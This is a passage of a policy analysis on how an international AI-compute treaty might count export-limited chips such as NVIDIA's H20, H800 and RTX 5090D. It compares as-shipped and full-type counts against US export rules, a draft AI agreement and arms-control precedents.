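Suppose a treaty capped each state at a total TPP of 15.8 million, counting each chip at the capability it shipped with. One state could hold 1,000 H100s and the other 6,686 H20s. If the second state linked all its H20s, it could at best match the first state's arithmetic performance, and it would use more electricity. The cap already accounts for this pooling because it applies to the combined TPP of all a state's chips, linked or not.

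Under a full-type count, the second state could hold only 1,000 H20s. Unless it could unlock them, it would have 15% of the first state's TPP under a cap that was supposed to be equal. The risk of an unlock could justify that result, but pooling can't, because linking the 1,000 chips wouldn't raise their total TPP.

The result is different if the treaty exempts weak chips. If it counted only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, the current US limit, none of the 6,686 H20s would count. Neither would the more than six million RTX PRO 5500s that Chinese buyers have reportedly ordered, if the cards comply with US rules by staying below 4,800. With a TPP just under that limit, these cards would together match the TPP of about 1.8 million H100s, although workstation cards would probably be harder to link than data-centre chips.

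A type rule would close this gap for the H20, which would count at 15,832 and lose its exemption. It would not stop a maker from designing a new, small chip with a TPP of 2,400 and selling it only at full capability. That chip would be the best of its type, so it would stay exempt, and a state could pool as many as it liked. Counting every AI chip at its own capability would cover both the H20 and the new chip.

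In practice, a treaty has to exempt some chips, because phones and laptops also contain circuits for AI arithmetic. It could set the exemption threshold low enough to make pooling unattractive. To match 1,000 H100s, a state would need about 3,300 chips with a TPP just below 4,800, but 33,000 chips just below 480, along with the servers and cables to connect them. Tang and Tran report similar reasoning about rented computing power. Several members of their working group noted that if a customer could split a job across roughly ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. But lower thresholds expose more ordinary users to checks.

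Pooling also undermines a discount for slow links. If negotiators had scaled each H800's count by its link speed, DeepSeek's cluster would have counted as

2,048 × 400 / 900 = 910

A discount for slow links would have counted DeepSeek's cluster as fewer than 2,048 H100s, even though its peak arithmetic equalled that of 2,048. The discount would have been wrong because DeepSeek ran most of the communication at the same time as computation, so the slow links hardly limited the cluster. The US government also stopped using link speed to identify restricted chips in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). A treaty that measures TPP can avoid the problem by giving no discount.

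### What if engineers recover more than the treaty measures?

A serious objection to as-shipped counts is that they rely on measured performance, and engineers keep finding ways around the limits reflected in those measurements. An inspector who timed a standard training program on H800s before DeepSeek published its methods might have recorded a much lower speed than DeepSeek later achieved. A treaty based on that test would have undercounted every H800 from then on. Counting limited chips at full capability would leave a margin for such discoveries.

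The reply works well against counts based on measured performance but is weaker against TPP, which uses the theoretical peak. DeepSeek's chips ran at less than half of their 16-bit peak, so better software could make them considerably faster without exceeding that peak.

Some improvements reduce the amount of arithmetic instead. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's LLaMA-3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. No count of chips reflects that saving. But a state with H100s can use the same model design, so the saving is a reason to lower the cap for everyone over time, not to raise only the count for limited chips.

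The H20 is the hardest case for the as-shipped count. It has 15% of an H100's TPP, but by ChinaTalk's figure it can generate answers at 120% of an H100's speed. An as-shipped count in TPP therefore undervalues it eightfold for that work. A full-type count would value it at 100% of an H100, which is much closer.

The US government seems to have recognised the gap and responded to the risk of pooling by adding measures that TPP leaves out. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that exports to China of the H20, and of any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, would need a licence. According to NVIDIA's statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

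A treaty could do the same by capping total memory bandwidth as well as total TPP. An H20 would then add more to the bandwidth total than an H100 does. The full-type count gets close to the right answer for the H20 only because the H100's high TPP happens to make up for leaving out bandwidth, and it still overstates the H20's arithmetic by a factor of 6.7. It doesn't make up for that omission with the Ascend 910, which has no stronger version, or with the H800, whose TPP is the same under both counts.

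## How do export rules and draft AI agreements count a limited chip?

US export law counts a limited chip as the product its maker sells, even if other products use the same die. For about a year, the law also included a test of what a chip could be made to do. The draft agreements on AI would measure groups of chips in TPP or in H100s, but their definitions have no rule for limited variants.

### "Programmable to have"

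The first broad US controls on AI chips came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China if it reached two thresholds: 4,800 for arithmetic, on an early version of TPP, and 600 gigabytes per second for links. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule, the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" links that fast.

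NVIDIA's A100 reached both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The A800, whose links run at 400 gigabytes per second, appeared in China within weeks of the rule. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Lee, in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The programming limit mattered because, under the rule's wording, a chip that merely left the factory with slower links could still have failed the test. NVIDIA wouldn't say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip, and the department declined to comment.

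One analyst told Lee that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. If it was, a type rule would have counted its links at 600 GB/s, because A100 links had already run at that speed. Under the 2022 rule, the resemblance didn't matter as long as nobody could program an A800 to reach the same speed. Whether the rule covered the A800 therefore depended on how NVIDIA had slowed the links, which it has never disclosed.

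| If the A800's links were limited by | Link speed under the 2022 test | Link speed under a type rule |
|---|---|---|
| A fuse that firmware cannot override | 400 | 600 |
| Wiring left off the circuit board | 400 | 600 |
| A setting in firmware that only NVIDIA can sign | Unclear | 600 |
| A setting the owner can change | 600 | 600 |

The third row is unclear because the phrase "programmable to have" doesn't specify who does the programming. NVIDIA can reprogram a chip whose limit is set in signed firmware, so on a strict reading the chip fails. On a looser reading, only what the owner can do counts, so the chip passes until someone steals the signing key or finds a flaw.

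Under the looser reading, a chip's status could change years after its sale. The memory cap on the CMP 170HX, the mining card built on the A100's die, held for about five years before a researcher found a way around it. A chip with a similar limit on its links would have complied with the rule for five years and then stopped complying. An export rule can do little about units that are already abroad, but the parties to a treaty could recount them.

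### TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the rule in October 2023 after learning that some chips outside the 2022 controls could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The new version removed the link threshold, including the words "programmable to have", from 3A090, the main entry for AI chips. (In its replies to public comments, the agency wrote that it had kept the link measure in 3A090, but the entry doesn't contain it. A separate entry with much lighter controls still has a link threshold of 150 gigabytes per second.) The A800 and the H800, with TPPs of 4,992 and 15,832, now needed a licence however slow their links were.

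The agency also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimetres.

The applicable area covers every logic die on the chip made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in all recent advanced processors. The H100 has a performance density of 15,832 / 814, or about 19. The two measures together define a stricter tier and a lighter one.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
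|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The 2023 rule let a company export data-centre chips in the lighter tier to China if it notified the agency and the agency raised no objection within 25 days.

The agency added density so that buyers could not match the restricted chips by pooling a larger number of small data-centre chips. A small chip sold at full capability has a low TPP but a high density, so the density measure covers chips that a type rule would miss.

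Density does the opposite for a large die with much of its capability turned off. The H20's density is

2,368 / 814 = 2.9,

which is under the 3.2 threshold, and its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400. It therefore fell outside both tiers. NVIDIA must have designed it with the table in hand. Now suppose another company made a chip with the same TPP on a die of 350 square millimetres and sold it at full capability.

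| | H20 | Invented small chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP as shipped | 2,368 | 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 350 mm² |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| 2023 rule | Outside both tiers | Stricter tier |
| Full-type count | 15,832 | 2,368 |

The two chips do the same arithmetic. American law treated the cut-down chip more leniently, although only that chip has disabled parts that could be restored. A type rule would treat the cut-down chip strictly and would not affect the small one. The agency wrote its measure to stop buyers from assembling big systems out of small chips. Dividing by the area of the whole die also rewards makers for disabling parts of large dies, though nothing in the agency's explanation suggests that it wanted this.

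### Do switched-off circuits count?

For density, they almost certainly do. The definition includes "all die area" of the relevant dies, with no exception for parts that don't work. The H20 depended on this reading. Its density would reach 3.2, and put it in the lighter tier, if the applicable area fell to

2,368 / 3.2 = 740 square millimetres,

or 74 less than the full die. With 66 of the 144 arithmetic blocks inactive, leaving out their area would have been enough if the blocks together take up at least a fifth of the die, as they surely do.

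The text on TPP can be read in two ways. The formula adds up "all processing units on the integrated circuit" at their highest theoretically possible speed. Read literally, this could include units that a fuse has switched off, which would give the H20 a TPP close to that of the complete design. But the technical note containing the formula also assumes that the theoretical maximum equals the highest figure the manufacturer claims for the chip in its manual or brochure. NVIDIA's claim for the H20 gives a TPP of 2,368.

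Even the brochure sentence can be read as a type rule. If "the integrated circuit" means the GH100 die rather than the H20 product, the highest claim is the one NVIDIA makes for the H100. No one seems to have applied the sentence that way. When the government stopped H20 exports in April 2025, it relied on the chip's memory bandwidth and links, which it probably wouldn't have needed to do if it had believed that the H20 already had the H100's TPP.

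The export rules are less clear about firmware caps. The 3A090 entry doesn't mention caps or disabled units, and the agency's replies to comments on the entry don't discuss them. The closest related question was about programmable chips, whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. The commenter noted that such a chip has no inherent speed and asked how to calculate one. The agency considered writing a practical guide but simplified the rule instead. Under the simplified text, a programmable chip presumably counts at the fastest configuration its maker advertises.

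NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090D at a speed that works out to a TPP of 4,750, but the card's circuits could theoretically reach about 6,700 if the cap is in software. NVIDIA sold the card openly in China for about seven months without public objection from Washington, which is decent evidence that officials accepted the advertised figure. It doesn't show that they accept firmware caps in general, because this card's limit may be in the silicon. There may also be a private ruling on capped chips, since exporters can ask the agency to classify a product and it doesn't normally publish its answers.

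The card also benefited from an exemption for chips that their makers do not design or market for data centres. These chips are outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. The RTX 5090D's die measures about 750 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.3, so as a data-centre product it would have been in the stricter tier. The RTX PRO 5500, the workstation card on the same die, would be in the same position with a TPP just under 4,800. The exemption depends on how NVIDIA designs and markets the card, while other parts of the regulations cover where a buyer installs it.

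Chipmakers, too, report performance by product rather than by die. The TPPs calculated from NVIDIA's data sheets for the two versions of the H100 are 15,832 and about 12,100, though both versions use the same die. Intel has long published an older export measure, adjusted peak performance, for each processor model. An as-shipped count could start from lists like these, but a full-type count would need a public record of which products use which die, which these lists don't include.

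### Rules that add up capability

The 3A090 thresholds apply to one chip at a time, so a limited chip either needs a licence or doesn't. A treaty would have to add chips together. American rules have done this in a few places, including the definition of a supercomputer. Since 2022, that definition has covered any system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and has a combined theoretical speed of at least 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits. Exporting parts for such a system in China requires a licence.

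The H20 is much closer to the H100 by this measure than by TPP. About 1,490 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold. The H20 is very slow at 64 bits but does 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, so about 4,550 H20s reach the 32-bit threshold. Roughly three H20s therefore count as one H100, compared with 6.7 by TPP, because NVIDIA limited the matrix cores far more than the ordinary ones. The definition doesn't mention disabled circuits either.

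One commenter pointed out that a computer centre might be under the threshold when an exporter ships to it, and that its operator could quietly upgrade it later. Any rule of this kind will have the same problem with restored chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that exporters should weigh the information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it didn't expect them to collect statements from every computer user in China. That may be reasonable for exporters, who lose control of a chip once they have sold it, but a treaty inspector would be able to return to the centre.

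#### The 2025 country allocations

The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, came closer than any other government measure to capping a country's total TPP. For most countries other than arms-embargoed states and a group of close allies, it set a national allocation of 790 million TPP (about 49,900 H100s) for 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for each buyer didn't count against the allocation.

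Each chip counted against a country's allocation at its own TPP. A country that chose the plug-in version of the H100 could therefore have imported about 65,000 cards, instead of the 49,900 that a full-type count would have allowed. Chips outside the stricter tier, such as the H20, didn't count against the allocation at all. The rule was therefore more generous for the H20 than an as-shipped count, and a country that had used its full allocation could have doubled its total TPP by buying about 334,000 H20s.

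None of this was ever put into practice. Most of the obligations were to begin on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime.

#### The 2026 rule for the H200

Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has reviewed applications to sell a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its main memory. The rule names two chips that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

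The easier review comes with conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product before export. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), the agency still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from other countries. Sales of a product to China also may not exceed half its sales to American customers. This last condition adds up capability but avoids the counting problem, because it compares sales of the same product and any per-chip figure cancels out.

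Under the 2026 rule, whether a chip is counted as shipped or at its type's maximum makes no difference for any product on the H100's die. The H20, the H100 and the H200 all have a TPP below the rule's limit of 21,000, and so does the complete 144-block design, at about 17,270. A restored H20 would therefore still be a chip that the agency is willing to consider. The choice would matter for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, some of which have a TPP of about 40,000. If NVIDIA capped one of these at 20,900, it would qualify under an as-shipped count but fail under a full-type count.

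The other is the laboratory test, which is meant to verify a product's performance and security, according to the agency's announcement of the rule. A performance test measures what a chip does when tested, so it fits a rule that counts products as shipped. It also gives officials more reliable evidence than marketing material.

The 2026 rule changed how officials review applications, but the 3A090 entry still determines which chips need a licence and defines TPP. Reports in October 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering "export-compliant" RTX PRO 5500s suggest the 4,800 threshold still mattered then.

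### How exporters measure a missile's range

An older export regime, the Missile Technology Control Regime, deals explicitly with restricted performance. It is an informal arrangement, begun in 1987, under which 35 governments apply the same rules to exports of missiles, drones and their parts. Its strictest category covers systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members presume they will refuse to export them.

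The regime's annex defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight. Governments calculate it from the system's design, assuming full tanks. They assume a rocket follows the trajectory that takes it furthest and a drone flies one way at its most fuel-efficient speed and height. They ignore external factors such as operational restrictions and the reach of the data link. So an exporter can't bring a drone's range under 300 kilometres by promising that its operator will turn back at 250, or by supplying a radio that loses contact at that distance. Governments also consider whether a buyer could trade payload for range, since a missile with a lighter warhead flies further.

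SALT II defined the range of cruise missiles in a similar way, but it then counted every missile of a type as having the range of the longest-range one. Under the export regime, only the range of the system being offered counts, so a version with a smaller fuel tank has a shorter range even if a longer-range version exists.

Applying this approach to chips would give a figure between the two counts. A driver that slows a card looks like an operational restriction, which the regime would ignore. A blown fuse looks more like a smaller fuel tank, which the regime would take into account. Signed firmware is harder to classify because it is built into the product, unlike the external constraints the annex lists. If the limit on the H20's matrix cores is in software and its missing blocks are fused off, a rule modelled on the missile regime might count the chip at about 9,400, compared with 2,368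 as shipped and 15,832 for the full type.

The definition hasn't stopped makers from designing to the threshold. For years, India and Russia gave the range of their BrahMos cruise missile as 290 kilometres. India joined the regime in June 2016, which removed the obstacle to a longer range, and in March 2017 India tested a version that was supposed to fly more than 400 kilometres. It is not publicly known whether the earlier missiles could have flown that far. Each government assesses its own exports, and other members mostly have to trust that assessment.

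### The H100 as a treaty unit

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states move every large group of AI chips, called a covered chip cluster, into declared, monitored facilities.

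The draft agreements count chips in H100-equivalents, each set at a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824 under the American formula. A cluster is covered if its chips are in one place or networked together, and if they exceed 16 H100-equivalents in either compute or memory. That means the TPPs of its chips add up to more than 253,184, or their combined memory is above 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the threshold is meant to leave out most household and personal use.

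A small difference in the unit could put sixteen H100s over a limit that is meant to allow them. NVIDIA's data sheet implies a TPP of 15,832 per H100, or 253,312 for sixteen, which is just above the limit. A version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the H100 at 15,840 and sets the threshold by computing capacity alone, without memory.

Leaving out memory affects limited variants much more than the rounding does. The table gives the number of chips at which a cluster would become covered. In it, the RTX 5090 serves as the full type for the RTX 5090D, and the figure for the H100 is the draft's own.

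| Chip | By TPP, as shipped | By TPP, full type | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (96 GB) | 107 | 17 | 14 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 51 | 51 | 17 |
| RTX 5090D (32 GB) | 54 | 38 | 41 |

The draft has no rule on whether an H20 counts at its capability as shipped or at the full capability of its type, but the memory limit makes the question almost irrelevant. An owner could keep at most thirteen H20s outside monitoring, and even with every block restored on every chip, their combined TPP would be about 225,000, which is below the limit. The RTX 5090D leaves a small gap, because forty cards are allowed and removing the cap from all of them would put them 6% over the TPP limit.

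Without the memory limit, an owner could keep 106 H20s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would take about two years to reach the amount of training that the agreement prohibits outright. If the owner managed to lift the limit on the H20s' matrix cores, the 106 chips would equal about 63 H100s and could reach that amount in six months. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent people from training a model across many small clusters. It also covers the H20 because NVIDIA gave that chip plenty of memory, but it would miss a variant with both its memory and its arithmetic speed cut.

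The draft also covers hardware not designed for AI if its owner could effectively repurpose it, and its notes extend monitoring to chips that "could be configured" for AI work. These provisions resemble the 2022 export test, but they determine only whether a chip is covered. The draft still counts a covered chip by its TPP.

Article V(7) counts broken, defective and surplus chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction. SALT II similarly kept a weapon in the count until its owner had removed it by an agreed procedure. A supporter of full-type counts could argue that if a dead H100 counts in full, an H20 with some dead blocks should too. But the provision could equally mean that a broken H20 counts as a working H20. The same paragraph bans salvaging parts from discarded chips without permission, which would cut off one source of supply for the workshops that rebuild graphics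 cards with extra memory.

The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex. Its Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the inspections, could propose changes to technical definitions, and the United States and China could each veto them. States would also have to register the "type" of every chip in a covered cluster, but the draft does not define the word. If "type" means the product name, the register would support an as-shipped count, but an inspector applying a type rule would also need to know which die each chip uses.

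Recent reports on verification also leave this question open. Baker and colleagues define an AI chip as one that efficiently carries out the operations needed to develop or run AI, with the H100 as their example. An H20 meets that definition, but the definition doesn't specify what capability to count it at. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement must specify which chip types it tracks, but takes no position on which ones to include. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which make up most of the chips whose firmware caps people are known to have removed.

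Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that states might agree to convert existing chips so that they are useful only for running finished models, not for training new ones. States would use firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licences. The agreement itself would then create capped chips, but a state would get no credit for converting its H100s under a full-type count. It would get none under an as-shipped count either, because the chips left the factory at full capability. The nearest precedent is START I's downloading, where the two governments agreed in advance how far a count could fall and what an owner had to destroy first.

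## What totals and incentives would each counting rule produce?

A treaty on AI chips could count limited variants in at least three ways. An as-shipped rule would count every chip at its capability when shipped, while a full-type rule would count every chip at the maximum capability of its model. A mixed rule would use the model's maximum only for chips with a firmware cap and count the rest as shipped.

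### One stock, three totals

An invented owner has 1,000 H100s, 1,000 H800s, 5,000 H20s and 2,000 RTX 5090Ds. The TPP per chip is 15,832 for the H100 and H800, 2,368 for the H20 and 4,750 for the RTX 5090D, compared with 6,704 for the full RTX 5090. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives speeds that match the TPP figures for the H100, H800 and H20. 3DTested also reported 4,750 for the RTX 5090D when NVIDIA announced it, so the assumptions about sparsity and bit length behind the graphics cards' figures are probably right.

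The table gives TPP in millions. For the mixed rule, it assumes that the RTX 5090D has a firmware cap and that all the H20's limits are in hardware.

| Chips | As-shipped rule | Full-type rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 | 15.832 | 15.832 |
| 1,000 H800s | 1,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 | 15.832 | 15.832 |
| 5,000 H20s | 5,000 × 2,368 = 11.840 | 5,000 × 15,832 = 79.160 | 11.840 |
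| 2,000 RTX 5090Ds | 2,000 × 4,750 = 9.500 | 2,000 × 6,704 = 13.408 | 13.408 |
| Total | 53.0 | 124.2 | 56.9 |

The H20s account for 67.3 million of the 71.2 million difference between the first two totals. Using the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card as the full type for the RTX 5090D would raise the second total further.

The mixed total is the least certain, since NVIDIA has not disclosed how it limited either chip. If the limit on the H20's matrix cores is in firmware, each H20 would count at about 9,355 and the total would rise to 91.8 million. If all the limits on both chips are in the silicon, the total would fall to 53.0 million. Two inspectors could therefore apply the mixed rule correctly to the same warehouse and differ by about 39 million because they made different assumptions about how the chips are limited.

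### Why the H800's count never changes

NVIDIA gave the H800 slower links than the H100 but the same AI arithmetic performance. The two chips therefore have the same TPP, which measures only arithmetic. Prices suggest that buyers didn't think the slower links mattered much. The research institute Epoch AI cites reports that a server with eight H800s sold for about $280,000 in China, compared with an estimated $270,000 for a similar H100 server.

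If a treaty also capped total link speed, the rules would give slightly different totals. The links of the H100s, H800s and H20s in the invented stock total 5.8 million gigabytes per second as shipped. Counting each H800's links at 900 gigabytes per second instead of 400 would raise this total by 9%, to 6.3 million.

Even that measure would leave out how many chips can share fast links. In 2023 NVIDIA marketed a switch for the H100's generation that could join 256 chips through NVLink. It now markets the same switch for groups of eight, and IFP speculates that NVIDIA disabled larger groups in firmware. If so, lifting that limit would let larger groups of H100s and H200s share fast links without changing any chip's TPP or link speed.

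### How much could an owner restore before the next inspection?

An as-shipped count would let an owner stay under the cap on inspection day and restore the chips afterwards. The restoration factor gives the most capability that each chip could gain.

| Chip | Calculation | Restoration factor (TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 / 15,832 | 1 |
| H800 | 15,832 / 15,832 | 1 |
| RTX 5090D | 6,704 / 4,750 | 1.41 |
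| H20 | 15,832 / 2,368 | 6.69 |

If an owner fully restores some chips, the uncounted capability is

chips restored × as-shipped TPP × (restoration factor − 1).

The number of chips restored depends on how many would work at full capability and how quickly the owner could restore them. Suppose inspectors visit the invented owner every 90 days and count 53.0 million TPP. The shares and speeds in the next table are also invented. Nobody is publicly known to have restored an H20 or removed the RTX 5090D's AI cap.

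| What the owner does between inspections | Chips restored | TPP gained per chip | Total gain | Excess over the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the H20's matrix limit with software that works on 80% of them | 4,000 | 6,987 | 27.9 million | 53% |
| Fully restores five H20s a day in a laboratory, where 10% are restorable | 450 | 13,464 | 6.1 million | 11% |
| Lifts the RTX 5090D's cap with software that works on 90% of them | 1,800 | 1,954 | 3.5 million | 7% |

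In the first row, the missing blocks stay off, so each H20 gains only a factor of about four, but the row still has by far the largest total. The RTX 5090D adds the least because its restoration factor is so low, even though the software works on nearly every card.

Inspections every 45 days would halve the laboratory's gain, but they would not stop an owner from installing the software the night after one and perhaps removing it before the next.

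The share of restorable chips also determines which count is closer to the truth. In the laboratory case, 500 of the 5,000 H20s are restorable, so the potential TPP of all 5,000 is 18.6 million. The as-shipped count is 6.7 million too low and the full-type count is 60.6 million too high. The full-type count is closer only if more than half of the chips could be fully restored, whatever the restoration factor. Governments might still prefer the full-type count when its error is larger, if they feared a hidden stock more than an unfair count.

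### What would owners buy?

Without a cap, most buyers who can get the full chip probably don't want the limited one. In estimating who owns NVIDIA's chips, Epoch AI assumes that the big American cloud companies have no need for the A800, H800 or H20. It also excludes these chips from its estimate for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. These are assumptions rather than purchase records, and there is at least one exception. In the last quarter in which NVIDIA sold the H20, it sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside China. At Epoch AI's average price for 2025, that would be about 44,000 chips. The customer may have got a discount or wanted the H20 for its memory.

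The H20 is more expensive than the H100 for arithmetic but cheaper for memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated that the average price in 2024 was about $12,200 for an H20 and about $28,200 across the H100 and H200. At those prices, the H20 cost about $5,200 per thousand TPP and the H100 about $1,800. For each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, the H20 cost about $3,000 and the H100 about $8,400.

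A full-type rule would make the H20 much less attractive, since each one would use as much quota as an H100. An owner who chose the H20 over the H100 would save about $16,000 but give up 85% of the arithmetic performance. Someone who only ran finished models might accept that, but the H200 would use the same quota, has faster memory than the H20, and matches the H100's arithmetic performance. By Epoch AI's estimates, the H200 costs about $4,000 more than the H100 because of its extra memory. An owner limited by quota rather than money would therefore choose the H200 for almost any job.

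SALT II created the same incentive at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where every silo counted in full. A full-type total for chips could likewise stay the same while real capability grew. If the invented owner replaced all 5,000 H20s with H100s, its counted total would stay at 124.2 million TPP, but its actual TPP would rise from 53.0 million to 120.3 million. A country could do this too. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 export policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. If China scrapped a million H20s to make room for a million H200s, its arithmetic capability would grow by the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s without using more quota. The H200s might cost $25 billion or more, before the 25% fee that the US government takes on these sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

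Negotiators could account for such swaps by setting a low cap from the start. But then a state with many H20s would have to replace them to get the capability the cap allowed, which is an odd result for a treaty meant to limit AI computing.

An as-shipped rule would have nearly the opposite effect. The quota for one H100 would cover 6.7 H20s, which together have eight times its memory bandwidth and cost 2.9 times as much. An owner who ran trained models would have good reason to buy H20s even if nobody could restore them to full capability. Buyers might also pay extra for a limited chip that they thought someone would unlock, as they did for the CMP 170HX mining card in 2026.

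### What would chipmakers design?

NVIDIA has repeatedly changed its designs to fit whatever the rules measure. The RTX 5090D V2 is a recent example. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*, which drew on leaks from before the card's launch, linked the card's memory bandwidth of 1.34 terabytes per second to a new limit of 1.4 terabytes per second for the Chinese market. A treaty's counting rule would probably influence designs similarly, at least if states under the cap bought enough chips.

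#### Under a full-type rule

A maker could avoid a full-type count by designing a separate, smaller die for the weaker product. NVIDIA already uses several dies for its graphics cards. A table in 3DTested's *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China* lists one die for the RTX 5090 and its China variants, another for the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti, a third for the RTX 5070 and a fourth for the RTX 5060 cards. The RTX 5080 uses all 84 arithmetic blocks on its die, so it has no disabled blocks to restore.

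If NVIDIA built a chip with the H20's capability in that way, it would count at 2,368 under every rule. Inspectors would have less to worry about, because an owner can't restore blocks that never existed. Designing another large die probably costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which would probably not deter NVIDIA if the market stayed large. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 brought in about 13% of the company's revenue from AI computing between February 2024 and April 2025. Applied to the $102.3 billion NVIDIA reported for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, that share comes to about $13 billion. A new design also takes time, so a maker might prefer to argue that an existing chip was already a separate type.

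The maker's labels could help with that argument. The RTX 5090 uses the GB202-300 die, the RTX 5090D uses the GB202-250, and the V2 uses the GB202-240. SlashGear called the change from the 250 to the 240 a switch to a new die variant, although 3DTested lists all three with the same 170 of 192 blocks active. The treaty would need to define how different two dies must be to count as separate types, as SALT II did for missiles with its 5% threshold. Otherwise a maker could escape the full-type count by printing a new number on the package.

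Counting every chip at the capability of the best product that uses its die design would also overcount chips with fewer dies per package. NVIDIA's B300 has two dies, and the B30A, a version proposed for China, would reportedly have had one. IFP put the B30A at roughly half the B300's performance for roughly half the price. The rule would count a B30A as a full B300, even though no one could restore a die that wasn't in the package. Dividing the B300's capability by its number of dies would avoid this.

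A full-type rule would also affect products unrelated to export controls. The plug-in H100's count would rise by 31%. The RTX 5070 Ti, which has 70 active blocks, would count as an RTX 5080 with 84, and the RTX 5060, which has 30, would count as an RTX 5060 Ti with 34. A maker would have a reason to offer fewer products on each die, or to hold back the fastest version because it would raise the count of all the others.

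The effect on weak dies depends on how many there are, which makers don't publish. For example, out of 1,000 dies, 700 might qualify for the best product, 200 for a lesser one and 100 for neither. If buyers stopped wanting the lesser product because it used a full chip's quota, the maker would have 700 dies to sell instead of 900, and each would have to cover 29% more manufacturing cost. The maker might scrap the 200 weak dies or sell them where no cap applied. It could also sell all 900 at the lesser specification, which would lower the count for the whole type.

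No such counting rule exists, so there is no public evidence of one having these effects. They are inferred from the costs, and the inference holds only if the capped market is large enough to matter to the maker.

#### Under an as-shipped or mixed rule

An as-shipped rule would reward a limit that looked firm to inspectors but could be lifted later. For example, a state's own chipmaker could limit a chip with a TPP of 12,000 to 2,400. Under a national cap of 12 million TPP, the state could then hold 5,000 of these chips instead of 1,000 full ones. If it had kept a way to lift the limit, it could raise its total to 60 million.

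Such a scheme would be expensive, because the state would have to make five times as many large dies and use a fifth of their capability while it waited. An inspector could reasonably ask why anyone would do that, particularly in a country short of advanced chips. The H20 has an innocent explanation, because American law made NVIDIA reduce the chip's capability before selling it to China. The same stock of cut-down dies would look much more suspicious if the maker had faced no such restriction.

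A mixed rule would give makers a reason to replace firmware caps with fuses. A fuse would lower the RTX 5090D's count from 6,704 to 4,750 and would cost little, because NVIDIA already uses fuses to disable blocks. Buyers with scarce quota would prefer the fused card, and fewer chips under the treaty would have caps that software could remove. But makers would also gain by claiming that a limit was in hardware when firmware could override it, so the rule would have to require evidence of how the maker had limited the chip.

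### Who would bear the overcount?

China holds nearly all the H20s, so a full-type rule would raise its total far more than any other country's. Researchers who estimate national totals already use, in effect, an as-shipped count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's to get its value in H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method. It estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s, equivalent to 223,658 H100s, along with 121,077 A800s and 116,423 H800s. A full-type rule would count each H20 as one H100, adding about 1.27 million H100-equivalents to the total. The figures for the A800s and H800s would stay the same.

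| Chips in China (millions of H100-equivalents) | As-shipped rule | Full-type rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 | 1.73 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.90 |
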